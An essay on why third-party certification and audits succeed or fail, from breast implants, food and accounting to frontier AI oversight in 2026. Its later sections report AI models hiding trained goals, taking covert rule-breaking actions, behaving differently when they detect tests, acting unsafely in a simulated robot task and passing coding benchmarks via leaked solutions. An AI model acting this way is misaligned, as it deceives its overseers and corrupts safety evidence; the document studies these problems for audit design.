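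French courts still disagreed about when TÜV became responsible, and that date determines which women are compensated. In February 2021 the Cour d'appel d'Aix-en-Provence (2021) became the first appeal court to hold TÜV liable, contradicting its own 2015 decision. DW's *PIP breast implants* (2021) reported that the court awarded €3,000 each to more than 13,000 women. The highest court partly quashed this ruling too, because the appeal court had held TÜV liable for implants sold from April 2001, although the fraud began in late 2002 and the auditors should have caught it in November 2004.

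An appeal court in Paris chose a later date, and both sides claimed victory. In Le Quotidien du Médecin, the women's lawyer welcomed the end of any doubt about TÜV's liability. TÜV Rheinland's statement, *Decision of the Paris Court of Appeal* (2021), stressed that the judges had dismissed many claims, including those of all the women who received implants before September 2006.

TÜV Rheinland, the certifier, argues in *Decisions of the French Supreme Court in the PIP breast implant case* (2023) that PIP deceived it as well. French criminal courts agreed that it was a victim of the fraud, and the rules required it to check procedures, not finished implants. This is a good answer to the complaint that it never tested the gel, but a weak excuse for overlooking the missing purchases, which PIP's own records showed.

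In January 2026 the Toulon court ordered the first final payments, of €6,000 to €47,000 each, to 371 women, according to Swissinfo's *Tribunal francés dicta indemnizaciones para 371 mujeres por implantes mamarios defectuosos*. Until then the women had received only advances. Their lawyer expects more rulings over the next two years. A certifier that discounts future costs at 10% a year, as in the earlier example, would value €1 due in 21 years at about 14 cents today. If the auditors had foreseen in 2004 how long the courts would take, the prospect of damages would have given TÜV little reason to be more careful.

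Lawmakers acted sooner than the courts. Since the European Union's new medical device rules took effect in 2021, certifiers have had to make unannounced visits to makers of riskier devices at least once every five years and to test samples.

### PrimusLabs and the contaminated melons

On 25 July 2011 an auditor spent about four hours at Jensen Farms, a melon grower in Colorado, and gave its packing house a "superior" score of 96%. Six days later the first person fell ill in a listeria outbreak caused by the farm's cantaloupes, which sickened at least 147 people and killed 33 of them. Government inspectors later found listeria on 13 of 39 swabs from the packing house, where water pooled on the floor and the equipment was hard to clean.

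The farm had hired PrimusLabs, a Californian food safety company, which subcontracted the audit to a smaller firm. Investigators for the House Energy and Commerce Committee (2012) found that the auditor had noted on the first page of his report that the farm put no disinfectant in its washing water. FDA guidance recommended disinfectant but was not binding, and the audit did not mark growers down for ignoring it, so he gave the farm a high score despite having recorded one of the dangers. A more independent auditor with the same checklist might have done the same.

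The brothers who ran the farm pleaded guilty to selling contaminated food and received five years' probation, including six months of home detention. Their company went bankrupt. The victims sued PrimusLabs, which argued that its contract was with the farm and that it owed no duty to people who ate the melons. In 2014 a federal judge in Maryland refused to dismiss one of these claims. In 2015 the victims settled with PrimusLabs and the companies that had sold the melons, on confidential terms.

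The settlement spared grieving families a trial, but it also left no jury to decide how careful a food auditor has to be. Other auditors could not find out how much the faulty score had cost PrimusLabs, so they had less reason to change their own checklists than they would have had after a large public verdict.

### What the audit supervisor can do

A supervisor can act before a bad audit costs anybody money. An accounting firm must register with the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board before it audits a company listed in the United States. The Board inspects firms with more than 100 such clients every year and the rest at least once every three years. Its inspectors choose some audits, read the files, question the staff and judge whether the auditors had enough evidence. The Board publishes these findings, except quality-control criticisms that the firm resolves within twelve months.

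If the Board suspects a serious breach, it can demand documents and testimony and hold a disciplinary hearing. It can then fine the firm, impose an outside monitor, ban individual auditors or cancel the firm's registration, which ends its work for listed companies. The firm can appeal to the SEC and then to the courts. The Board's hearings are usually private, so investors may keep relying on an auditor without knowing that it faces charges. The Board cannot order an auditor to compensate investors, and its fines fund scholarships for accounting students.

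Regulators can close a small audit firm much more easily than a large one. In May 2024 the SEC permanently barred BF Borgers, a Colorado firm with hundreds of clients, after finding that it had faked or skipped work behind more than 1,500 company filings. Its clients had to find new auditors quickly. If a regulator closed one of the four largest firms, thousands of companies would have to choose among the other three, and the largest firms probably know that this makes them harder to close.

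The share of inspected audits in which the auditor had too little evidence for its opinion rose from 29% in 2020 to 34% in 2021, 40% in 2022 and 46% in 2023, then fell to 39% in 2024. At the four largest American firms, it fell from 26% in 2023 to 20% in 2024. These figures do not show whether audits in general got worse and then better, because the Board's inspectors favour risky audits and may have become stricter.

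The Board nearly disappeared in 2025. House Republicans proposed moving its work to the SEC as part of a large budget bill, but the Senate's parliamentarian ruled that the plan broke the rules for such bills. The SEC's new chairman then asked the Board's head, Erica Williams, to leave, and she did. The Board still existed at the start of 2026, with a budget about 9% smaller, and in January the SEC named a new Board chairman and three new members.

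Supporters of the merger argued that it would avoid duplication, and the SEC already had to approve the Board's rules and budget. Critics feared that the SEC would lose experienced inspectors and pay less attention to audits. The episode shows how quickly politicians can weaken a supervisor without abolishing it. Brundage and colleagues use the Board as a model for an "auditor of auditors" in AI, and such a body could face the same pressure.

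### Whether inspections improved audits

Some foreign governments used to keep the Board's inspectors out, so researchers could compare foreign auditors that the Board could inspect with those it could not. *Does PCAOB Inspection Access Improve Audit Quality?* (Phillip Lamoreaux, 2016) found that the auditors open to inspection issued more warnings that a client might fail and reported more weaknesses in clients' controls. Their clients also showed fewer signs of manipulating profits. Countries that admit inspectors may differ in other ways, but this comparison is better than looking at audits before and after 2003, when much else changed.

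Investors seem to have trusted companies' reported profits more once the Board began inspecting their auditors. *Public Oversight and Reporting Credibility* (Gipper, Leuz and Maffett, 2020) found that share prices responded more strongly to unexpected profits after inspections of a company's auditor began. Investors would have less reason to react if they thought the figures were invented. The Board inspected different auditors at different times, so a general change in the stock market is unlikely to explain the result.

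Supervision also drove out some weak firms. DeFond and Lennox (2011) found that more than 600 small auditors stopped auditing listed companies between 2001 and 2008, and that these firms had done worse work than those that stayed. The departing firms' clients then seemed to get better audits, but stricter supervision left small companies with fewer auditors to choose from.

Inspections mattered enough to the large firms that one of them, KPMG, cheated. It hired former Board employees, who helped it find out which of its audits inspectors would examine, and staff then improved those files. The SEC fined KPMG $50 million in 2019. A firm can lower its published fault rate this way without improving its other audits, so inspectors have to keep secret which audits they will examine.

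### Supervising certifiers and laboratories

Certifiers outside finance usually answer to an accreditation body. Its assessors read the certifier's procedures, sample its files and watch its auditors at work. If they find serious faults, the body can suspend or withdraw accreditation. Outsiders can usually look up which certifiers are accredited, but not what the assessors found.

An accreditation body also earns its fees from the certifiers it checks, so it has the same conflict of interest as a certifier paid by the companies it certifies. European law reduces this conflict by allowing each country only one national accreditation body, which may not make a profit or compete with bodies abroad. In the United States several accreditation bodies compete, so a certifier that finds one too strict can try another. Accreditation bodies also review one another, as American accounting firms did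 before 2002.

The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the federal workplace regulator, has supervised American testing laboratories such as UL through a recognition programme since 1988. A laboratory applies to test particular kinds of product at particular sites. OSHA examines its equipment, methods and independence, then publishes a preliminary decision and invites comments. The laboratory must renew its recognition every five years, and OSHA audits it in between. The laboratory must also inspect the factories that use its mark.

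| | Audit supervisor | Accreditation body | OSHA's laboratory programme |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Whom it supervises** | Auditors of listed companies | Certifiers and laboratories | Laboratories that approve workplace equipment |
| **Source of its power** | Federal law | Contracts, and in Europe also law | Federal regulation |
| **What the public sees** | Faults in individual audits, without clients' names | Who holds accreditation, and for what | Which laboratories OSHA recognises, and for what |
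| **Strongest penalty** | Loss of registration, and fines | Loss of accreditation | Loss of recognition |

OSHA requires laboratories to be independent of the manufacturers whose products they test, but manufacturers still choose and pay them, which gives laboratories a reason to be lenient. OSHA's programme therefore depends on catching lenient laboratories. The European Commission asked OSHA to accept manufacturers' own declarations that their products are safe, as European law does for products such as kettles. OSHA refused in 2010, partly because it would have needed an expensive new system for checking products already on sale.

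Researchers know much less about whether accreditation or laboratory recognition works, mainly because the bodies that run these schemes don't publish detailed findings. Few withdrawals could mean that the checkers are good or that their supervisors are lenient.

### What happened to Andersen's other clients

On 10 January 2002 Arthur Andersen admitted that its staff had destroyed a significant number of Enron documents. *Shredded Reputation* (Chaney and Philipich, 2002) found that over the next three days the share prices of 284 of Andersen's other large clients fell by about 2% more than the wider market's movements would predict. The share prices of clients of the Houston office, which had audited Enron, fell further. Chaney and Philipich concluded that investors had lost some confidence in every set of accounts that Andersen had approved.

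Other news may explain the fall. Nelson, Price and Rountree (2008), in *The Market Reaction to Arthur Andersen's Role in the Enron Scandal*, pointed out that Andersen had many energy clients, particularly in Houston, and that energy shares fell on the same days. After controlling for industry, they found that Andersen's clients did not do significantly worse than those of other large auditors. This seriously weakens the original study, because the Houston result had looked like its best evidence.

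Even a clear fall could have meant either that investors trusted the accounts less or that they realised a ruined Andersen could not pay damages if the accounts proved wrong. Studies from countries where investors rarely win much from auditors help to separate these explanations.

In Germany, where the law capped damages, KPMG had approved the accounts of ComROAD, a technology company that had invented nearly all of its sales. *Does Auditor Reputation Matter?* (Weber, Willenborg and Zhang, 2008) found that KPMG's other German clients lost about 3% of their value around the news. Skinner and Srinivasan (2012) studied the Japanese auditor ChuoAoyama after an accounting fraud at the cosmetics company Kanebo. About a quarter of ChuoAoyama's clients left as doubts about its work grew, before it was clear that the firm would close. These studies make it likely that auditors lose trust after a scandal,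 although we cannot tell from the prices of January 2002 how much trust Andersen lost.

Andersen's clients had more reason to leave after prosecutors charged the firm in March 2002. The Supreme Court overturned the firm's conviction in 2005, but by then it had almost no business left. Damage to its reputation may have been the main cause of the collapse, or clients may have left because a convicted firm could no longer audit them.

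### The infant-milk scandal in China

Andersen's clients could replace their auditor, but a Chinese dairy cannot easily change its country of origin. In September 2008 Chinese authorities announced that infant formula from Sanlu, one of the country's largest dairy companies, contained melamine, an industrial chemical that causes kidney stones. About 294,000 children became ill and at least six died.

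The authorities had exempted Sanlu's formula from routine government inspection, as they did for products with a good record. A parent could easily take this as a sign of quality. Suppliers had also found that adding melamine to watered-down milk let it pass the usual test, which estimates protein from nitrogen. Melamine is two-thirds nitrogen, so one gram counts as more than four grams of milk protein.

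Inspectors then tested formula from 109 companies and found melamine in products from 22 of them. The other 87 passed, but this seems to have helped them little abroad. Bai, Gazze and Wang (2022), in *Collective Reputation in Trade*, estimated that the contaminated companies' export revenue fell by 84% relative to the national trend. The effect on uncontaminated dairy companies was 64% as large, and those that had passed the government's tests did no better than untested companies.

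Some countries banned Chinese dairy products, so shoppers' distrust doesn't explain all of this fall. But the bans also treated clean and contaminated companies alike. Foreign buyers apparently gave little weight to a clean result from the same authorities that had exempted Sanlu.

Parents in mainland China stayed wary for years. So many bought foreign formula in Hong Kong that in March 2013 Hong Kong's government limited each traveller to 1.8 kilograms. Chinese brands won back much of the market only around the end of the decade. New problems prolonged the distrust, including a 2012 recall after inspectors found mercury in formula from Yili, another large dairy company, so the slow recovery doesn't show how long distrust would have lasted after a single scandal.

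### Confidence or lack of choice

People kept relying on company audits after Enron and WorldCom, perhaps because the frauds became public, investigators explained them and Congress changed the rules. But people also had little choice, since every listed company needs an audit and nearly all large ones use the same four firms. Patients in Europe were in a similar position after the PIP scandal, because every legal breast implant there still carried a CE mark.

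Exposure and reform are evidently not enough to bring buyers back quickly. Chinese parents knew what had gone wrong with domestic formula. Courts had imposed severe sentences, including two executions, and the government had abolished the inspection exemption and passed a new food safety law. Many parents who could afford foreign formula still avoided Chinese brands. Demand for Guatemalan raspberries also failed to recover fully after growers had solved their problem.

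Reform appears more effective in the research on audit inspections. Investors could not avoid audited accounts, but they could decide how much weight to give reported profits, and they gave those profits more weight once inspections began. The new inspectors may have been easier to believe because they worked for a body that had never vouched for Enron, whereas the assurances in China came from a government that had vouched for Sanlu.

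The Jensen Farms outbreak also hurt demand for melons from California growers who had nothing to do with the company. In 2012 those growers adopted a compulsory programme of audits by government inspectors, funded by a levy on each carton. More private certificates would have been less trouble, but the growers seem to have understood that these would not reassure buyers, because Jensen Farms had held a "superior" score from a private auditor.

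People probably kept relying on audits more because they had little choice than because of reform, though inspections did make audits somewhat more deserving of that reliance. Shoppers can ignore a voluntary mark much more easily than investors can ignore an audit, so it is better evidence of confidence if shoppers keep using a mark after a scandal. This holds only if they heard about the scandal, and most visitors to websites with a TRUSTe seal never heard that anything had gone wrong.

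## How frontier AI companies are checked at the end of 2026

No frontier AI model carries a public mark showing that an outsider found it safe. Developers mostly test their own models and publish a summary of the results. They invite a few outside groups to see more than the public does. Companies can also buy certificates for their management or for particular products. In September 2026 six companies promised to bring in outside auditors, and lawmakers in California, Illinois and the European Union have begun to set rules for such checks.

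### Safety teams and system cards

Before a release, a developer's safety staff test whether the model could help someone make a biological weapon or break into a computer network, whether it refuses dangerous requests, and whether it deceives users. They compare the results with thresholds the company set in documents such as OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy. At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the evidence, senior managers decide, and a board committee oversees them.

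The public sees a system card, which summarises the company's internal review of a model's abilities, risks and safeguards and can run to more than 100 pages. The full test records stay inside the company. The card resembles the declaration that a kettle maker signs before printing a CE mark, except that the kettle maker has to meet rules written by someone else.

If a model crosses a threshold, the company decides whether to add safeguards, delay the release or revise the threshold. OpenAI's April 2025 Preparedness Framework says the company may adjust its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. For years companies could also decide whether and when to publish a card. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and published its card about three weeks later, and xAI launched Grok 4 that July without one.

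Since January 2026, a California law called SB 53 has made some of this compulsory. A developer must publish a report when it releases a new frontier model. The largest developers must also publish and follow a safety framework, summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk, and disclose the extent to which outside evaluators took part. The state can seek a penalty of up to $1 million for each violation, including a false statement about catastrophic risk. Developers still write most of the safety rules that they can be penalised for breaking.

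### Outside reviewers

METR, a Californian non-profit that measures what AI systems can do on their own, does work closer to a private audit. Anthropic writes risk reports, which argue from evidence that its models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe, for example by sabotaging the company's work. METR reviewed the first, a pilot published in October 2025, and has reviewed later ones. For the pilot, METR saw material that Anthropic kept from the public, and agreed that the risk was very low but disputed some of the reasoning.

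METR checks whether the evidence supports Anthropic's conclusion, so it assesses the company's own argument rather than applying an outside standard. Another competent reviewer could weigh the same evidence differently. METR tells outsiders more than most private auditors do by publishing its reviews, including its disagreements, but it cannot stop a release.

Payment creates less of a conflict of interest here than in most audits, because METR says it does not take money from AI companies for its evaluations, although it has used free access to their models and free computing credits. Anthropic still chooses its reviewer and decides what to show it, so METR depends on the company's goodwill for its next review, much as an auditor depends on a client for next year's fee.

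Evaluators who work inside a company could learn things that a finished report leaves out, such as that managers overruled a worried engineer last week. In an essay of 12 September 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to embedded third-party evaluators. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, pledged to match the commitment.

Working on site doesn't make an evaluator independent, however. Arthur Andersen's auditors had permanent offices in Enron's headquarters. American bank regulators also keep examiners at the largest banks, but a bank cannot dismiss its examiners. The value of the two pledges will depend on who can dismiss the evaluators and whom the evaluators may tell if they find something alarming.

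Two government institutes, Britain's AI Security Institute and America's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, test some models before release under voluntary agreements with developers. Taxpayers pay the testers, and a developer cannot replace them with a more lenient team, but it can refuse them access. In 2025 the American centre found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that operates a computer for its user. An attacker who combined them with another technique could take over the agent about half the time. OpenAI said it fixed the flaws within one business day.

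That case shows what confidential testing can do when the company wants to know the results. The institutes choose their own tests and publish some of the results, sometimes leaving out details that would help attackers. Neither institute can order a developer to hold back a model, so a developer fixes the problems they find only if it agrees to or fears the publicity.

### Certificates for managers and for agents

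The certificate a frontier developer can most easily show the public is for ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard published in December 2023 for how an organisation manages AI. To meet it, a company must decide who is responsible for its AI, assess the risks and the effects on people, check its own performance and correct faults. Anthropic announced in January 2025 that it had earned a certificate from Schellman, an American assessment firm accredited by the ANSI National Accreditation Board.

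A certifier normally returns every year and can suspend or withdraw the certificate. Outsiders can learn that a company holds one and which activities it covers, but not what the assessors found. Like ISO 9001, the standard covers procedures, so a developer could follow its procedures exactly, misjudge a model's dangers and keep the certificate.

AIUC-1 is closer to a product test. It covers AI agents, systems that carry out tasks by using other software, such as a program that answers a shop's customers and issues refunds. The standard comes from the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a start-up that also works on insurance for agents. *Schellman CEO* (Desai, 2026), an opinion piece for Fortune, describes a new joint offering from AIUC and the AICPA, the American accountants' professional body. It combines AIUC-1 certification with a SOC 2 examination and includes quarterly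 technical tests of the agents.

This offering combines two different kinds of check. In a SOC 2 examination, an accountant gives an opinion on a company's controls over matters such as security and confidentiality. Companies usually show the report only to customers and others who agree to keep it private. A company can show its AIUC-1 certificate to anybody.

Quarterly testing is frequent for a certification scheme, but an agent can change many times in three months. The link with insurance resembles the early days of UL. However, the certificate covers an agent, which is often another company's product built on a frontier model, so it provides little information about how that model's developer trains its next one.

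### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and six technology executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. An executive order of the same day told federal agencies to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" where the law allows, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*. The American Presidency Project, a university archive, holds the one-page text of the accord. The six executives were the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and Nvidia, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* lists others who attended but did not sign, including Satya Nadella of Microsoft and Jeff Bezos, the founder of Amazon.

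The Accord sets out four "layers of controls and audits". The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) reproduces much of the wording:

1. The company monitors its models' capabilities and alignment (whether they behave as intended) during training and deployment. The text names cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and says models must not "hack or access technical systems in unintended ways".
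2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that somebody fixes the problems it finds.
3. An "independent external auditor or evaluator" assesses whether the controls work.
4. An independent committee of the board receives the reports of both the internal team and the outside auditor, and ensures that the company fixes the problems they identify.

The first two layers are internal review, and the third is a private audit. The fourth addresses the weakness seen at Takata, where honest employees reported to managers who had reasons to ignore them. The Accord does not create a certificate or a public mark.

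The agreement has no legal force, though Trump called it "morally binding". The National Law Review notes that it imposes no penalties and gives no federal agency the job of checking compliance. It doesn't specify who qualifies as an auditor, what independence requires, how to test the controls or what the board committee should do if the auditor finds a serious problem. It also doesn't specify whether anyone must publish the results, so the public may have to rely on a company's own claim that it passed.

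Desai worries that two developers could keep the same promise with audits of very different quality. One might hire a firm that helped design the controls under review, or agree a scope too narrow to cover the main dangers. She wants minimum qualifications for auditors, disclosure of conflicts of interest, and an independent check on the quality of their work. Schellman, which she runs, sells accredited AI assurance and would probably gain from such rules, which is a reason to read her remedies with some care, but the gaps she describes are plain from the text.

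One defence of the Accord is that AI changes too quickly for detailed rules. The National Law Review suggests that a duty to have effective controls and independent tests may stay relevant longer than a rule about how to build a model. This is a good reason to leave out test methods, but a much weaker reason to leave out rules on who can dismiss the auditor or whether the auditor may also sell the company advice. Those rules would not go out of date with the next model.

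The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to develop standards, and the text says it "may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" later. A law based on the Accord could fill most of the gaps.

On 3 December, members of the government's AI task force met the companies and set dates. CNA (2026) reports the White House's account of what the companies agreed:

| Date | What the companies agreed |
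|---|---|
| **31 December 2026** | Form the internal team and hire the external auditor |
| **31 December 2026** | Announce a process for introducing the internal controls |
| **31 January 2027** | Have minimum internal standards for those controls in place |
| **31 January 2027** | "Aim" for a board committee to meet and review compliance |

The auditors are due to be hired a month before the standards are due. This order may not be a mistake, because a new auditor could spend the month learning how the company works. But an auditor that helps write the standards would later be checking its own work, which is the conflict Desai describes. CNA reports dates for hiring the auditor, but not for delivering or publishing a first report.

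### California, Illinois and the European code

California has passed two laws that deal with the checkers. AB 1405 provides for AI auditors to register and sets rules on their independence. The 2025 draft also gave people a way to report an auditor's misconduct to the state. Registration lets customers identify an auditor and gives the authorities a list to work from. Unlike accreditation, it does not show that the auditor is competent.

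SB 813 lets organisations seek official designation as verifiers of AI systems, and taking part is voluntary. The arrangement resembles the federal programme that recognises American testing laboratories, because a public authority oversees checkers that firms may choose to use.

SB 813 also raises the question of how much weight courts should give a successful audit. An early version would have protected a certified developer from some lawsuits over injury or property damage. Such protection would give developers a strong reason to volunteer, but also a reason to seek out the most lenient verifier, whose certificate would protect them just as well. The "due diligence" defence gave British supermarkets a similar incentive. If a court treats an audit only as evidence, the injured person can still argue that the auditor looked in the wrong place, so a rigorous audit helps the developer more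 than a lax one.

Illinois's SB 315 requires audits of frontier developers from 2028. Developers will no longer be able to show they are careful by volunteering for an audit, but careless developers will have to be audited too.

Signing the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary, but the duties behind it come from the EU's AI Act and apply whether or not a developer signs. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed in 2025, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused. Under the safety and security chapter, developers of the most capable models commit to having qualified, independent outsiders evaluate those models. There are exceptions for a model that is about as safe as one already assessed, and for a developer that searched early enough for a qualified evaluator but failed to find one.

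Results go to the European Commission's AI Office in a report on each model, while the public may get only a summary. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine developers that break the Act up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. This is one of the few arrangements now in force in which someone outside the company can both read the findings and punish the company. The second exception could weaken this arrangement, because there are still few evaluators to choose from.

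The code also covers more kinds of harm than the American state laws. Brundage and colleagues compared them on four groups of risk: deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour, theft or tampering, and social harms such as addiction to chatbots or encouragement of self-harm. They judged that the code covers the first three fully and the fourth partly. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act fully cover only theft and tampering, and leave out social harms.

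### How an accurate audit can mislead

Brundage and colleagues describe four ways an auditor can assess a model correctly but still misjudge the company that made it. The auditor may examine the company's best-known model while a riskier one runs internally. The company may change a filter or connect a new tool after the test, so the audited system is no longer the one in use. Parts that are safe separately may be dangerous together, as when a model that refuses harmful requests in a chat carries out a long series of tasks that together amount to a harmful request. The company may also protect its public service well but store the model's weights, the numbers that make it work, where a thief could copy them and run the model without any safeguards.

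They propose four AI Assurance Levels to show how many such errors an audit rules out. Accountants already make a simpler distinction between "limited" and "reasonable" assurance.

| Level | Time and access | What the auditor can detect | What the auditor must still take on trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| **AAL-1, limited** | Weeks to a few months, testing one system from outside with a few internal documents | Dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal, and glaring gaps in safeguards | Most of what the company says about itself |
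| **AAL-2, moderate** | Months, with some access to the model's workings, test records and staff | Carelessness, and selective reporting of good results | That the sample is typical and the company isn't deceiving the auditor |
| **AAL-3, high** | Several years, with full access and authority to examine anything | Most concealment, including large secret training runs | That the monitoring works and at least one auditor is honest and competent |
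| **AAL-4, very high** | Continuous, with several independent teams, surprise visits and checks of the hardware | Deliberate deception, including fairly small secret training runs | That nobody has found an entirely new way to cheat |

Suppose a company is secretly training a more dangerous model than the one it has submitted. An AAL-1 auditor would ask about other models and have to rely on the company's answer. An AAL-2 auditor would interview staff and look at some records of how the company used its computers, but the company could easily show the auditor the wrong ones. An AAL-3 auditor would try to account for all of the company's major computing and should notice a large gap. An AAL-4 auditor would also check that nobody had tampered with the chips or the monitoring system.

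A short outside test can miss rare failures even in the model it examines, just as an auditor's sample of invoices can miss rare errors. If a model gives dangerous help once in 10,000 attempts, a tester who makes 1,000 random attempts has about a 90% chance of never seeing it.

Nobody has tested whether auditors at each level catch what the scheme predicts, but a small experiment by Anthropic supports the general idea that access matters. *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025) describes how researchers trained a model to pursue a hidden goal and asked four teams to find out what was wrong with it. The three teams that could study the model's workings and training data succeeded, while the fourth, which could only talk to the model, failed. With so few teams and only one model, this could partly be luck. All four teams also knew there was something to find, which a real auditor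 would not know.

In January 2026 Brundage and colleagues described AAL-1 as the peak of current practice, and noted that such a limited review would not count as an audit under some accounting standards. They recommended AAL-1 as a minimum for all frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. They thought AAL-2 would be feasible by mid-2026, and the two highest levels perhaps in 2027 if large investments began soon.

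Their very rough cost estimates are $300,000 to $600,000 for AAL-1, $1 million or more for AAL-2, and several million dollars a year for the highest levels. Enron paid Andersen far more for a single year's audit, and a company that can afford to train a frontier model can probably afford an audit at any of these levels. It looks harder to give auditors secure access, find enough qualified people and develop methods that work.

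The scheme also shows how much the word "independent" leaves open in the Accord. An auditor could satisfy the third layer by spending a few weeks on the controls and relying mostly on what managers say, or by staying for years with permission to open any file. The embedded evaluators might get access close to AAL-3, but that level also requires someone other than the audited company to pay and an oversight body to receive the full reports.

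### The arrangements and the five conditions

The column for a testable standard is the hardest to fill in. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) notes that building evaluations that reliably capture what assessors want to measure remains "notoriously difficult", and that people disagree about which risks matter most. "Unknown" in the table means that the rule is not settled or that there is no good public evidence yet.

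| Arrangement | Do sound firms volunteer more readily? | Is the standard testable? | Is the checker independent? | Are bad results published? | What follows a failure? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **System cards** | No signal where the law requires a report | Partly, but the company sets it | No | Some, as the company chooses | The company decides; fines in California for breaking its own rules |
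| **METR's reviews** | Possibly, as few firms invite them | No fixed standard | Free of fees, but needs the firm's cooperation | Yes, except confidential details | Criticism only |
| **Embedded evaluators** | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| **Government institutes** | Unknown | Partly | Yes, but firms control access | Some | No power to stop a release |
| **ISO/IEC 42001** | Unknown | Yes for procedures, not for a model's safety | The firm chooses and pays | No | Loss of the certificate |
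| **AIUC-1 with SOC 2** | Unknown | Partly, through repeated tests | The firm chooses and pays | Unknown for AIUC-1; SOC 2 reports are usually private | Loss of the certificate |
| **White House Accord** | Unknown | Not yet; minimum standards due in January 2027 | Undefined | No duty to publish | No penalty |
| **California's AB 1405 and SB 813** | Unknown | Unknown | AB 1405 sets rules; their effect is unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
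| **Illinois's SB 315** | Not applicable, as audits are compulsory | Unknown before 2028 | Unknown before 2028 | Unknown before 2028 | Unknown before 2028 |
| **EU code of practice** | Weak signal, as the law applies to all | Partly | Required, with exceptions | To the AI Office; perhaps a public summary | Fines under the AI Act |

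## Whether the conditions carry over to frontier AI

People who want certificates or audits for frontier AI often point to kettles, company accounts and food. The comparison works only if AI companies can meet the conditions that made those checks useful. That requires six premises:

1. Checkers can test for what the certificate promises.
2. The system in use is the one they checked.
3. People notice failures and can trace the cause.
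4. Checkers can stay independent of a handful of very rich companies.
5. Insurers, customers, governments or courts reward companies that pass.
6. People who rely on the mark understand what it covers.

TRUSTe's privacy seal lasted for years without meeting most of these conditions. Someone could probably sell an AI safety mark without meeting them either, but whether the public should rely on the mark depends on them.

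### Testing for safety

Programming should be one of the easiest AI skills to test, because a program either works or it doesn't. SWE-bench Verified, a widely used programming test, gives a model a description of a fault in real software. The model writes a fix, and hidden checks are run to see whether it works. Three software engineers reviewed each problem before OpenAI published the final set of 500 in 2024.

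The test still turned out to be badly flawed. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that OpenAI engineers re-examined 138 problems that one of the company's models often failed. They found serious faults in 59.4% of them, or about 82 problems, which is 16% of the whole test. One problem's hidden checks required a function with a particular name that the instructions never mentioned. A model that solved all but the faulty problems would score about 84%, and the best models had already reached 80.9%.

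Some models had evidently also seen answers to the test in training. Models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google could each reproduce some of the original fixes or problem descriptions, which are public. Epoch AI, a research group, now labels the test "Flawed" on its page *SWE-bench Verified*.

OpenAI recommended a harder test, SWE-bench Pro, and the best score on it rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* then estimated that about 30% of the test's 731 tasks were broken, and the company withdrew its recommendation. The best score was higher than the share of sound tasks, so the model must have passed some broken ones. Some broken tasks had checks loose enough to accept an incomplete fix. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis, which ranks models, had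 already dropped the test because some models copied solutions from the software's public history.

Safety decisions often depend on these tests of ability, because companies add safeguards when a model seems capable of something dangerous. The results can understate a model's ability if the questions are unfair, or overstate it if the answers have leaked.

Safety is harder to test than programming, partly because a model may recognise a test. In September 2025 OpenAI and Apollo Research, a group that tests AI models for deception, published an experiment on covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule. Training reduced these from 13% of test runs to 0.4% in OpenAI's o3 model. But as *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) explains, covert behaviour rose when the researchers suppressed the models' reasoning about whether they were in a test, and fell when they added it. Some of the improvement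 may therefore have come from the model getting better at spotting tests.

Later evidence suggests that the distortion can be modest. *SayDo* (2026) tested models that control robots in a simulation. In hazardous tasks, their written reasoning suggested that they suspected a test in 19% of cases where they gave a single answer, and in 6% where they controlled the robot step by step. Most of these cases came from one model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. It acted unsafely in 24% of the runs where it suspected a test and in 39% of the others. If suspicion caused that whole difference and arose in a fifth of runs, the measured rate of unsafe runs would be 36% instead of 39%.

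An error of that size would be tolerable. But a model may recognise a test without writing that down, and the GPT models showed too little reasoning to judge whether they had. Suspecting a test also doesn't always make a model more careful. In one run, a model wrote that the correct response to a simulated test might be to refuse, decided that it was probably expected to pour the liquid, and poured it.

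An auditor cannot correct for test detection by marking every result down, because the error can go in either direction. *EvalDetectBench* (2026), which British government researchers helped to write, notes that a model may behave well because it detects a test, or badly because it detects that nothing in a simulation has consequences. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) studied 37 openly available models and found that their ability to recognise tests varied with family, size and training. A correction that works for one model may therefore be wrong for another.

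Auditors can avoid some of these problems by checking what a company did and said as well as how its model behaves. *The Necessity of AI Audit Standards Boards* (Manheim, Martin and colleagues, 2024) compares AI with medicines and nuclear power, where nobody can judge safety from the finished product alone. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (2026) likewise calls for checks on the process and the outcome. An auditor could establish whether a company ran the tests it reported, left out bad results, or switched on the filter it described. Two competent auditors with the same access should usually agree on such questions.

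This is a good reply, but it supports a more limited promise. TÜV Rheinland approved a breast implant maker's procedures while the maker used the wrong gel. Even an honest AI company could follow every procedure and still miss a danger that its tests were not designed to find. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies the risk of losing control of AI, told NPR that it is very hard to make test results informative outside the settings tested (*This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, 2026). An auditor can certify that a particular version of a model refused 99% of a stated set of requests, but no test yet justifies certifying that a frontier model is safe.

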